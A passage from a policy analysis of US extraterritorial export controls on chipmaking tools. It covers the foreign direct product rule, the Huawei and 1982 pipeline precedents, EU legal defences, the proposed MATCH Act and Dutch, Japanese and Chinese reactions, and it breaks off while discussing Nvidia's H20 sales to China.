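Every row describes the same machine. The United States has no authority over it under the usual parts limit but almost certainly does under the chip test, so whether American law applies depends mainly on which test BIS chooses.

The question about American technology is the hardest to answer. The American Enterprise Institute suggests using the foreign direct product rule against Dutch machines partly because Cymer, in California, makes their light sources. But the Bureau of Industry and Security has advised exporters that a product is not necessarily covered by the rule just because one of its parts is. Washington has a much stronger claim based on the chips inside the machines.

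Despite the exemption, a company based in the Netherlands or Japan still needs an American licence to transfer one of these older machines from one user to another within China when the new user is one of the chipmakers that BIS has specially marked on the Entity List. But the exemption leaves the main decision to the exporting country. ASML (2024) interpreted the rule this way when BIS published it, telling investors that the newly listed Chinese sites might lose access to its immersion machines if the Dutch authorities made a similar security assessment.

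Washington could reach the same machine less contentiously by refusing to let Cymer's light sources leave California if they were going into machines for China. This would be an ordinary export control on an American product, and the House version of the MATCH Act explicitly allows it (U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026)). ASML could try to switch from Cymer to Japan's Gigaphoton, but would still need to replace its other American parts.

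### What happens to a company that disobeys

American law allows fines of up to $1 million per criminal violation and up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of a sale, or $120 million for the machine in the example. In 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling more than seven million drives to Huawei in breach of the foreign direct product rule. Seagate is run from California, so it was easier to punish than a Dutch or Taiwanese company would be.

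For a company with few American assets, the bigger threat is losing American supplies. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars others from supplying a company with any goods subject to US export rules. In April 2018 it issued one against the Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE, which had broken an earlier settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE announced within a month that it had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

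The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also threatens governments in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, its November 2026 rule on AI chips. BIS says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade those countries' status in the American export system. The foreign companies involved could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List. These threats concern chips rather than chipmaking tools, but they show what the current administration is prepared to consider.

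A denial order against ASML would also harm the American AI industry, which depends on ASML's machines, so a fine or a ban limited to parts for Chinese orders is a more credible threat.

### Huawei in 2020: the rule stops TSMC

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The listing cut Huawei off from most American suppliers, but TSMC could keep making the chips Huawei designed because their American content was below 25%. Huawei was then TSMC's second-largest customer, accounting for about 14% of its revenue.

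On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. It gave manufacturers 120 days to finish work already under way. In August it extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so a company such as Taiwan's MediaTek needed an American licence to sell Huawei replacements.

TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders as soon as BIS announced the May rule and ended shipments by mid-September. Huawei lost its source of advanced processors for phones, network equipment and AI. TSMC was hurt much less because other customers bought the capacity Huawei had used, and its revenue still grew by about 25% in 2020.

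Huawei was briefly the world's largest smartphone maker in mid-2020, but by 2021 it had dropped out of the top five. Its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Part of the decline came from selling its Honor phone business in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor largely because it could no longer get enough chips for it.

The company survived. In August 2023 it released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan. But its new chips are harder to make. According to the American Enterprise Institute, SMIC's 5 nm process costs an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and as few as 20% of the chips work. The institute estimates that China produces only 1–2% as much computing power as the American-led chip industry.

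Huawei also continued to benefit from TSMC's factories. The American Enterprise Institute finds that most of the AI accelerators Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 contained TSMC-made chips, which it says Huawei imported before American sanctions took effect. Those earlier imports are probably not the whole explanation. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei.

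The rule achieved its immediate aim by making a foreign company drop one of its best customers within four months. It set Huawei back several years in phones and longer in AI chips. But it also gave Huawei a strong reason to help SMIC improve, which SMIC could do with Dutch and Japanese machines.

### The Soviet gas pipeline in 1982: the allies refuse

The United States claimed similar authority over European companies in 1982 and lost. Western European governments had agreed to finance a pipeline from Siberia and buy the gas it carried. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, even if they had already signed contracts.

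The European companies most affected were building turbines and compressors for the pipeline. John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy made turbines to designs by the American company General Electric. They could not fulfil their contracts without breaking American law.

European governments told their companies to deliver despite the American order. On 2 August, Britain used a 1980 law to forbid John Brown and three other companies from complying with it. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors, and West Germany and Italy also backed their companies. In September, a Dutch court required Sensor Nederland, another American-owned company, to supply seismic equipment that a French company had ordered for the Soviet Union. The court found that international law gave the United States no basis for controlling the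 sale.

The Reagan administration punished several of the companies by cutting them off from American supplies, but the deliveries continued. On 13 November, less than five months after extending the ban, Reagan lifted it. He announced that the allies had agreed to study tighter controls on trade with the Soviet Union, though France denied being part of any agreement. The pipeline opened soon afterwards.

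### Why TSMC complied and the turbine makers did not

The most important difference is how much each company needed American supplies. TSMC could not run its factories for long without American machines, parts and software, and American customers provided well over half of its revenue. The turbine makers needed much less, so Washington could hurt them but could not physically stop them. Some of the General Electric rotors for the pipeline had already arrived, and the French company Alsthom could make more itself.

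The home government's position was almost as important. Taiwan relies on the United States to help it deter a Chinese attack, and it did not order TSMC to supply Huawei, so TSMC had only the US order to obey. The European companies had two conflicting orders, and they obeyed the one from the government that controlled the territory where their factories were.

Compliance also cost TSMC less than it would have cost the European firms. TSMC could sell its capacity to other customers, but a half-built turbine for a Siberian pipeline had no other buyer. Western Europe was in recession, and its governments wanted the jobs as well as the gas. They also resented that Reagan was still selling American grain to the Soviet Union.

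ChinaTalk considers the 1982 precedent a poor guide to a new American order on chipmaking tools. It argues that Reagan's order was sudden, whereas the Netherlands and Japan have had years of negotiation and warning. It also argues that the two countries have implicitly accepted American authority over these tools by letting Washington use the foreign direct product rule against smuggling elsewhere. It adds that the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, while a ban on tools threatens only the profits of particular companies.

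The long negotiations make a sudden revolt less likely, but accepting American help against smugglers is very different from accepting American control over sales that Dutch law allows. The claim about profits is also too narrow. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) argues that European governments do not share Washington's interest in undermining China's AI sector and that China might punish the Netherlands if ASML withdrew its engineers. The Dutch government could reasonably regard such punishment as a threat to the whole economy.

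ASML's situation today is similar to TSMC's in 2020, because it depends on American parts. The Dutch government's position is closer to that of the Europeans in 1982. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November 2026 that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

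The Dutch government could oppose an American rule more easily than it could order ASML to break it by delivering machines to SMIC, because Washington could then cut off ASML's parts and endanger the Netherlands' most valuable company. The United States could therefore probably compel ASML to comply for a time. But the Dutch government might respond by no longer sharing information about its exports or by declining to write the next control. American officials need its help because they cannot inspect every shipment from the Netherlands themselves.

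### The EU's legal defences

The European Union has adopted two laws against this kind of foreign pressure since 1982. The first, the blocking statute of 1996, responded to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, lets them sue for losses those laws cause, and stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously harm it.

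American export control rules are not in the annex. The Commission could add them unless the European Parliament or the member states objected, but experience with Iran suggests that this would not help much. In 2018 the EU added to the annex the sanctions that Trump had restored after leaving the Iran nuclear agreement. The French energy company Total still abandoned its Iranian gas project, and many other European companies left too, because they feared losing access to American banks and customers more than penalties at home.

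The statute is also hard to enforce, because a company that gives up a sale can often say it did so for commercial reasons. In 2021, in a case between Iran's Bank Melli and a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, the EU's highest court ruled that a company need not normally explain why it ended a contract, but that if there is evidence it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove it had another reason. ASML could not easily claim a commercial reason, since everyone would know why it had stopped selling to China. But no European court could make Cymer ship a light source from California.

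The newer defence is the anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023. The EU can use it when another country restricts or threatens to restrict trade or investment to force a policy on the EU or a member state. An American deadline for the Netherlands to change its export controls would fit this description well. The EU could respond with tariffs, limits on American service companies, exclusion from public contracts or export controls of its own.

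The process is slow by design. The Commission can take about four months to investigate. A qualified majority of member states, normally at least 15 of the 27 countries representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must then agree that coercion has occurred. The EU must also try to negotiate before it retaliates. Many governments would hesitate to start a trade war with the country that helps defend them, particularly over the sales of one Dutch company.

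The instrument may still deter Washington if American officials believe the EU would use it. In late November 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed", but Xinhua reports only an offer of closer coordination, not a threat to use the instrument. Japan and South Korea cannot use either EU law.

China's own law could put allied companies under more pressure than the European ones do. People's Daily Online reports that on 7 April 2026 China's State Council issued regulations allowing countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial rules that harm Chinese interests. If Beijing applied these countermeasures to companies as well as governments, ASML could face American penalties for supplying SMIC and Chinese penalties for refusing.

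Allied governments' most effective legal defence against US extraterritorial rules so far has been to adopt their own export controls, as the Netherlands did for older immersion lithography machines in 2024. The United States also benefited, because it could expect a Dutch law to last longer than a US order imposed on ASML.

### Removing American parts

Foreign companies can also respond by buying less from the United States. If an American part brings a whole product under American law, customers may pay more for a product without one. American suppliers then lose business, and fewer foreign-made products fall under Washington's authority.

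This happened, at least to some extent, with communications satellites. American satellite makers had helped investigate failed Chinese rocket launches in the 1990s, and Congress feared they had taught China how to improve its missiles. From March 1999 it treated all commercial satellites and their parts as weapons. There was no de minimis limit, so a single controlled American part could subject a French satellite to American arms-export law. In practice, China could neither buy nor launch a satellite that contained such a part.

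Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, developed a satellite model that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several between 2005 and 2012. By one widely quoted estimate, American companies' share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83% in 1999 to 50% in 2008, while Alcatel's share roughly doubled to more than 20% between 1998 and 2004.

Market share is weak evidence for critics' claim that the controls caused the decline. Customers worldwide ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites a year, so one or two contracts could move a company's share by several points. Demand also collapsed after the telecoms crash of 2001, and European manufacturers merged into stronger competitors with government support. Another figure often quoted in Congress, a fall from 73% in 1995 to about a quarter in 2005, starts four years before the controls,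 so it includes losses they could not have caused.

Alcatel's new satellite is better evidence. Its main selling point was that it contained no controlled American parts, and Alcatel is unlikely to have paid to develop it if customers didn't care about the controls. The controls probably caused some of the lost business, but nobody has shown that they caused most of it.

Removing every American part was also difficult. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million for exporting controlled electronics without permission, including parts that had ended up in the supposedly unrestricted satellites. Thales Alenia then stopped offering them.

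The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules in 2014. The reform, which began in 2013, created a version of the foreign direct product rule for spacecraft to preserve some of the old restrictions, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. Foreign-made products going to China still fall under US rules if they contain any amount of controlled American satellite parts, because no de minimis exemption applies.

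ASML would find it much harder to escape American law than Alcatel did. It could replace the Cymer light source and every other American part, but its machines would still contain chips made with American tools. To avoid the chip test, ASML would need chips from factories that use no tools made with the listed American technology, including those from Applied Materials, Lam and KLA. Few if any such factories exist outside China.

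The wider test may therefore delay the removal of American parts, but it also gives more companies a reason to try. A foundry choosing between an American etching machine and a similar one from Tokyo Electron now has a legal reason to prefer the Japanese one, though it would gain little until it could replace all its American tools. Chinese companies have a much stronger incentive. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that the company had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards in three years to escape American restrictions.

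## Coordination under threat: the MATCH Act and the allied response

American officials can already legally block many of ASML's sales to China, but since December 2024 they have exempted most exports from the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act would put a deadline on that exemption by giving allied governments a few months to adopt American controls on chipmaking tools. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on their companies. Congressional leaders attached a version of the bill to the annual defence bill in December 2026, so the United States may soon find out how far it can compel its allies.

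### What the House bill would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. It would keep certain tools out of every Chinese-owned factory in China and stop certain Chinese companies from buying almost any foreign equipment.

Officials would list any tool that no adversary country makes both in large numbers and to the standard of the world's leading product. Congress would list some tools from the start, including every immersion DUV machine, however old or imprecise. It would also list etching and deposition tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between layers of stacked memory, and cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. ASML is still allowed to sell its NXT:1980i to many Chinese companies, but under the House bill it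 could sell the machine in China only to plants that foreign companies already owned.

A tool counts only if the United States can claim authority over it, but Congress would use the broadest tests available. A tool would qualify if it contained one controlled American part, or one chip that officials presume came from a factory that uses American tools. Almost every modern machine meets at least one of those tests.

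The restricted buyers include every Chinese fab that makes advanced chips and every facility of Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, including those that make only ordinary chips. They also include all Chinese toolmakers, so Naura and AMEC would lose many of the foreign components they still depend on. A factory would remain restricted after one of these companies sold it. The restrictions would also cover the factories of companies that do joint research with them, and this provision is not limited to China. Read literally, it could cover a European firm's factory in Europe if the firm had a research agreement with Huawei.

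The timetable starts when the bill becomes law. American diplomats begin talks at once, and officials have 60 days to list the tools and factories. At 90 days they brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might help. At 150 days they must either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted controls with the same practical effect or name the countries that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete, verifiable steps. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the extension. The Netherlands took 11 months to bring in much narrower controls after October 2022.

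If an ally misses the deadline, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to that country's exports. It could claim authority over the machines themselves, stop American parts from going into machines for China, or both. It must also require an American licence for servicing at restricted factories and refuse every application. The servicing rule would also apply to countries that had met the deadline. If South Korea alone missed it, a Japanese engineer working at SMIC would still formally need an American licence.

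Officials could lift the controls once an ally complied, but they wouldn't have to. Allies would have less reason to comply because they couldn't be sure that doing so would free their companies from the controls. If an ally later weakened its rules, officials would have to restore the controls within 60 days of determining that it had. American toolmakers would face the new countrywide controls at 150 days whatever the allies did. The law would expire after five years.

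### How Congress changed the bill

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced their own version on 13 April, with the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, among the co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) puts more emphasis on persuasion and describes a diplomatic agreement, helped by "positive incentives", as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". In June, Baumgartner proposed adding a milder House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the defence bill.

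| | House bill, April | Senate bill, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools and factories due | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Standard for export licences | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted factories | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Licence required |
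| American controls follow if officials | do not certify that all allies comply | certify that talks with an ally have failed | do not certify that all allies comply |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

What triggers the American controls may matter more than the dates. Under the House bill, the controls take effect unless officials certify that every ally complies. Under the Senate bill, officials judge each ally separately. Before they can act against one, they must certify that it has not adopted the controls, that they have exhausted diplomacy without success, and that further delay would materially harm national security. A reluctant president could therefore avoid imposing controls much more easily under the Senate bill, because officials who certified nothing would miss a legal deadline but no American controls would follow.

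The Senate sponsors also defined more precisely when China counts as able to make a tool itself. Chinese firms must be able to meet 75% of demand from adversary countries, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere must be at least as willing to buy the Chinese tool as the market leader's. If Chinese companies supplied 70% of the country's demand for a type of etcher, American and allied firms might still have to give up the other 30%. In both April bills, officials apply the test as of the date of enactment, so a tool would not come off the list because China caught up later. Because the Senate bill has no expiry date, it could keep ASML out of the Chinese market long after Chinese factories had stopped needing its machines.

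Baumgartner's June amendment gave allies more time and a larger role. Officials would consult them when drawing up the lists and could keep certifications confidential, which would help a government that wanted to comply without telling Beijing. A presumption of denial would let officials approve an occasional sale, and an ally could require licenses for servicing without promising to deny them. But the amendment also required the Commerce Department to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers, explaining the new controls and the penalties for breaking them.

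Another clause in the amendment would bar the Commerce Department from granting an extension in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over companies from allied countries. Washington has a fair reason to avoid penalising its own firms for a shared policy, but the clause would make it harder for allies to believe that the bill was only about security. A Japanese minister, for example, could conclude that Congress was also protecting Applied Materials from competition with Tokyo Electron.

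By July, lawmakers were trying to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The plan gained momentum in the autumn from a scandal over a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. American officials have accused the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The scandal involved American chips, not Dutch machines. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three bills the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Days later, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego suggested that the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until the next year, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports.

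The MATCH Act was in the defence bill when a senior House Republican released the text on the evening of 8 December. McGuire told Reuters that lawmakers had softened the original, but that the bill would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would also press allies to stop servicing tools in Chinese fabs, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

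The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defence bill on 9 December, with votes in both chambers to follow. Neither chamber had voted by that day, though Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the chip controls within days. The MATCH Act is harder to stop as part of the defence bill, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century and a president who disliked one part would have to veto all of it. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

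### The case for a deadline

Supporters of the bill can point to four years of negotiation that left important gaps. The Netherlands and Japan restricted new machines, but by December 2026 neither had banned its engineers from advanced Chinese fabs or adopted a countrywide ban on older immersion machines. Chiu (2026) adds in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that continued servicing speeds up the development of China's own immersion tools, which are not yet ready for production. If that is right, each year of delay gives Chinese engineers help that cannot be reversed.

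Chiu's argument also counts against the bill in one respect, because he thinks existing American rules already allow Washington to respond to the servicing. Existing rules also allow much of the rest of what the bill would require. For example, the Commerce Department could end the Dutch and Japanese exemption now. The MATCH Act would mostly require officials to use powers they already have and have chosen not to use.

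The second argument is about fairness to American companies. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA have had to leave fabs where ASML and Tokyo Electron still work, and the sponsors of both April bills say they want a "level global playing field". This complaint is reasonable, and unequal rules are hard to defend on security grounds, because the fab keeps running while only the American firm loses money. But relaxing American rules would also level the field, so fairness justifies equal treatment but not, by itself, a ban. A ban also needs evidence that stopping the sales would slow China. That evidence is good for lithography and its servicing but much weaker for etching.

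Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the United States must rally its partners to keep such equipment from China's military. Supporters of the MATCH Act think a deadline would help. An American negotiator who can choose to wait will find it hard to refuse when The Hague asks for another six months, but if Congress has fixed the date, the negotiator can honestly reply that nobody in the room can change it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise, provided the other side believes that freedom is gone.

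A deadline can also help allied ministers. A Dutch minister who privately favoured a servicing ban could tell ASML that it would face either a Dutch rule or an American one. Something like this may have happened when the Dutch began requiring export licences for older immersion machines in 2024.

So far, however, the threat has produced more lobbying than alignment. Eight months after Baumgartner introduced his bill, the Netherlands had sent ministers to Washington several times to argue against it and had not adopted the controls it would require. This doesn't prove that the deadline would fail, because a government has little reason to concede before the bill becomes law. It may even withhold a concession it is willing to make, to have something to offer when the deadline arrives.

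### How allies and Beijing responded

The Dutch government has led the opposition. In June, Dutch cabinet members were in Washington for talks on the bill for the second time in a short period, and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, seemed mainly irritated afterward, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). By November the government was calling the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

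The Dutch government argues that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export and that the MATCH Act is unnecessary. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" given the rules and agreements already in place, according to China Money Network's *Dutch Minister Heads to Washington to Challenge China Chip Restrictions* (2026). He also promised to look for "a common solution" with the Americans. The government might therefore accept a further control that it had negotiated with Washington.

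In early December, Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to the Gulf for two days of talks with the American government and members of Congress. He wanted changes to the MATCH Act, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that Dutch members of parliament and other European governments joined the effort, but that the outcome increasingly seemed beyond their control.

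The European Commission and European trade ministers have publicly supported the Dutch. Their interest goes well beyond ASML, because a precedent that lets Congress set Dutch export policy could apply to any European company that uses American parts. They have issued statements and lobbied, but they have not threatened to use the EU's anti-coercion instrument.

Germany has a more direct stake because the bill covers components. Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, so Germany could count as an "allied supplier country" that has to adopt its own controls. Baumgartner's June amendment names optics and lasers as components that officials should consider. A German rule on optics for machines going to China would give Washington another way to stop ASML's sales there even if the Dutch refused to act, since no other company could supply the mirrors and lenses. The German government would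 face the same choice as the Dutch, but with less money at risk, because Zeiss would keep most of its business with ASML.

IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as Japanese companies at risk. Tokyo Electron is probably the most exposed, since it sells cryogenic etchers and other tools on the April bill's list. But Japanese sales to China have already begun to fall, and the bill would impose the same limits on Tokyo Electron's American competitors. Japan also relies heavily on American forces to deter China. Complying would therefore hurt Japan less than the Netherlands, and a quarrel with Washington would be more dangerous for it. If Japan adopted the controls first, the Dutch would find it harder to argue that the bill was unworkable.

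South Korea's largest chip companies would lose relatively little. Samsung and SK Hynix could keep buying tools for the Chinese plants they already own, though not for new ones. They might even gain, because the bill would slow CXMT and YMTC, their main Chinese rivals in memory. South Korea's toolmakers are smaller and would bear more of the cost. The allies therefore have different interests in the bill, and a united refusal is unlikely.

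ASML has the most to lose from the MATCH Act. JPMorgan estimated that the act could cut ASML's revenue by 10% and, in the worst case, eliminate up to half of what it earns from servicing immersion machines (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). A company in that position might prefer to lose the sales under an American order, because it could then tell Chinese customers that it had no choice. The Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad describes ASML as at risk of coming under pressure from two governments, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

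Beijing denounced the American plan in July as a threat to global supply chains, Chow reports. Its April 2026 regulations, which allow countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial rules, could let it back that objection by penalizing American allies that comply with the plan. China's State Council issued the regulations five days after Baumgartner introduced his bill, though it must have begun drafting them much earlier. Even before Beijing punishes anyone, compliance looks riskier to Dutch or Japanese ministers who think it might.

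### When a threat works

An ally complies with a threat if the probability of enforcement times the penalty exceeds what compliance costs it:

p × P > K

K is the ally's net cost of complying, which is lost profits plus expected Chinese retaliation, minus the security benefit and any compensation. P is everything the ally would lose if it refused and Washington enforced the law, and p is the ally's estimate of the probability that Washington would enforce it.

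The MATCH Act's main penalty for an ally that refuses to comply is weak, because Washington would block the same sales the ally would have blocked by complying. A government that dislikes the controls may prefer to refuse, since Washington might never impose them. If it does, Beijing will probably blame Washington more than The Hague.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an ally's companies would lose $5 billion in profits over five years if it complied. If the ally also expects $2 billion of Chinese retaliation and values the security benefit at $1.5 billion, its net cost of complying is $5.5 billion.

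If the ally refuses and Washington enforces the law, the ally's companies still lose $5 billion and it gets the same security benefit. The expected cost of retaliation falls to $500 million because the ally did not choose the ban, but American licensing delays and the loss of control over its own exports cost it another $1 billion. Its net loss is $5 billion, so the ally does slightly better by refusing, even if it is certain that Washington will act.

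Washington can change this by adding other penalties, such as tariffs or limits on unrelated technology. Suppose these would cost the ally another $3 billion, which raises P to $8 billion. The expected cost of refusing, in billions of dollars, now depends on how likely the ally thinks enforcement is:

| Chance of enforcement | Cost of refusing, export controls only | Cost of refusing, with extra penalties | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice with extra penalties |
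|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 | 8.00 | 5.50 | Comply |
| 75% | 3.75 | 6.00 | 5.50 | Comply |
| 50% | 2.50 | 4.00 | 5.50 | Refuse |
| 25% | 1.25 | 2.00 | 5.50 | Refuse |

With the extra penalties, the ally complies only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above about 69%. If it thinks the chance is 50%, Washington would have to raise the extra penalties from $3 billion to more than $6 billion, or keep them at $3 billion and offer a little over $1.5 billion in compensation, which would bring the cost of complying below $4 billion. A threat and an offer can work together, and the Senate sponsors were probably right to stress incentives, although they set aside no money for them.

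The example leaves out the value a government places on independence, which could change the result in either direction. A government that wants to control its own licences may adopt its own rule to avoid an American one, as the Netherlands did in 2024. The June amendment gives it more reason to do so than the April bills did, because a presumption of denial still leaves the government some licences to decide. But a government that has called a foreign demand unacceptable, as the Dutch have, also suffers politically at home if it gives in.

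### Would the president enforce it?

An ally has several reasons to doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. The president's own appointees would decide whether foreign controls have "the same practical effect" as American ones. If Trump wanted a trade deal with China or wanted to avoid a dispute with Europe, the appointees could accept a modest Dutch rule as equivalent. American toolmakers would struggle to challenge that decision in court, because the April House bill and the June amendment would both apply an existing law that exempts export control decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agencies.

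The TikTok law of 2024 is a worrying precedent for supporters of the MATCH Act, which relies on the same kind of fixed deadline and single extension. Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market by January 2025, and allowed one extension of up to 90 days. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it until a deal for the American business closed in January 2026. The Dutch government could reasonably expect the MATCH Act to be enforced later than its legal deadline too.

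The White House has also told the EU that Congress is driving the bill on its own, according to a senior European official cited in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). This could mean the administration does not want the law and would enforce it weakly. It could also be a bargaining tactic, since American officials may get more from the Europeans by presenting themselves as the reasonable side. European governments cannot easily tell which is true, and the first possibility gives them a reason to wait.

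There is also evidence that Washington would enforce the law. In its AI Action Plan, the same administration threatened to use tariffs and the foreign direct product rule against allies that backfill. Members of both parties support the bill, and Congress would require annual reports on which allies had fallen short, so a president who ignored the law would face criticism every year. A new president will also take office in January 2029, well within the five-year term. The chance of enforcement is probably well above zero but too low for an ally to treat it as certain. In that range, the ally's decision in the invented example depends on the extra penalties and any compensation.

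ASML may react differently from the Dutch government. A government can accept a 50% chance that Washington blocks some Chinese sales, but ASML can't take the same risk with its whole business, because it would have to stop production without American parts. Banks, insurers and suppliers would also press it to be careful. ASML might therefore stop many sales soon after the law passed, even while the Dutch government was still protesting, which would give the United States the company's compliance without the government's cooperation.

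### Would compliance won this way last?

ASML's compliance might be enough to control sales of new lithography machines. Immersion machines are huge, ASML sells a limited number to China each year, and each needs a team to install it, so Washington would probably learn of a forbidden delivery.

Servicing is much harder to monitor. The bill's definition covers remote work such as software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance practice. An engineer in the Netherlands can do some of this on a video call, and local contractors could hire many of the on-site staff. American officials would need Dutch licensing officers and customs inspectors to look for violations and share what they found. They would be unlikely to search thoroughly if they thought the rule illegitimate.

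A reluctant ally could also adopt the American list but enforce it weakly, for example by reading the definition of servicing narrowly or taking two years to investigate a suspicious shipment. Baumgartner's June amendment would partly address this by letting Washington bring back its controls if an ally weakened its rules through its handling of licences. But American officials would first have to notice the change, and then be willing to reopen a dispute with an ally they had publicly certified as compliant.

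The threat would expire after five years under the House versions. A Dutch or Japanese control might last longer, since governments rarely hurry to repeal security laws and Chinese customers might have found other suppliers by then. But the EUV restriction has survived since 2019 largely because successive Dutch governments had their own reasons to keep it. A parliament that adopted a servicing ban only to avoid American penalties would have no such reason once the penalties expired. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, the Reagan administration lifted its sanctions before the Europeans had even changed their policy.

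The greater harm may come when Washington seeks its next controls. As Chinese toolmakers improve, it will want to restrict parts, materials and machines that are not yet on any control list, and it will need allied companies and governments to explain which ones China cannot replace. After 2022 the allies shared some of that knowledge because they were helping to design the controls. If they expect each disclosure to lead to a new American demand, they will have reason to share less. European firms would also have a stronger motive to remove American parts from their products.

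How much this matters depends on the kind of victory Washington wants. Someone who expects a decisive AI system before 2030 could accept five years of grudging compliance, because ASML would have stopped selling immersion machines to China during the years that counted. To keep a lead for decades, Washington needs allies who keep updating their controls, report violations and bear losses without a new threat each time.

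The third premise, that the United States cannot compel its allies' lasting cooperation without unacceptable consequences, is therefore too strong for some controls and about right for others. Washington can probably stop ASML from selling China new immersion machines for several years. It is much less likely to succeed in forcing the Netherlands and Japan to police servicing, share intelligence and write the next round of controls. Those tasks become more important as China learns to replace the tools it can no longer buy.

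## Consistency: selling to China while asking allies not to

The fourth premise of the argument is that pursuing American dominance gives allies reasons to refuse to cooperate when they are free to choose. American dealings with China may be one such reason. Washington asks the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales to China on the grounds that advanced chips in Chinese hands are dangerous. Yet since 2025 the Trump administration has approved sales of American AI chips to China, asked for a share of the revenue, and suspended one of its export controls as part of a trade truce.

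### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China in 2023 and kept its processing power below the limits that BIS had just set. The chip still moved data to and from memory quickly, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Three months later, officials assured the company that they would grant the licences. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

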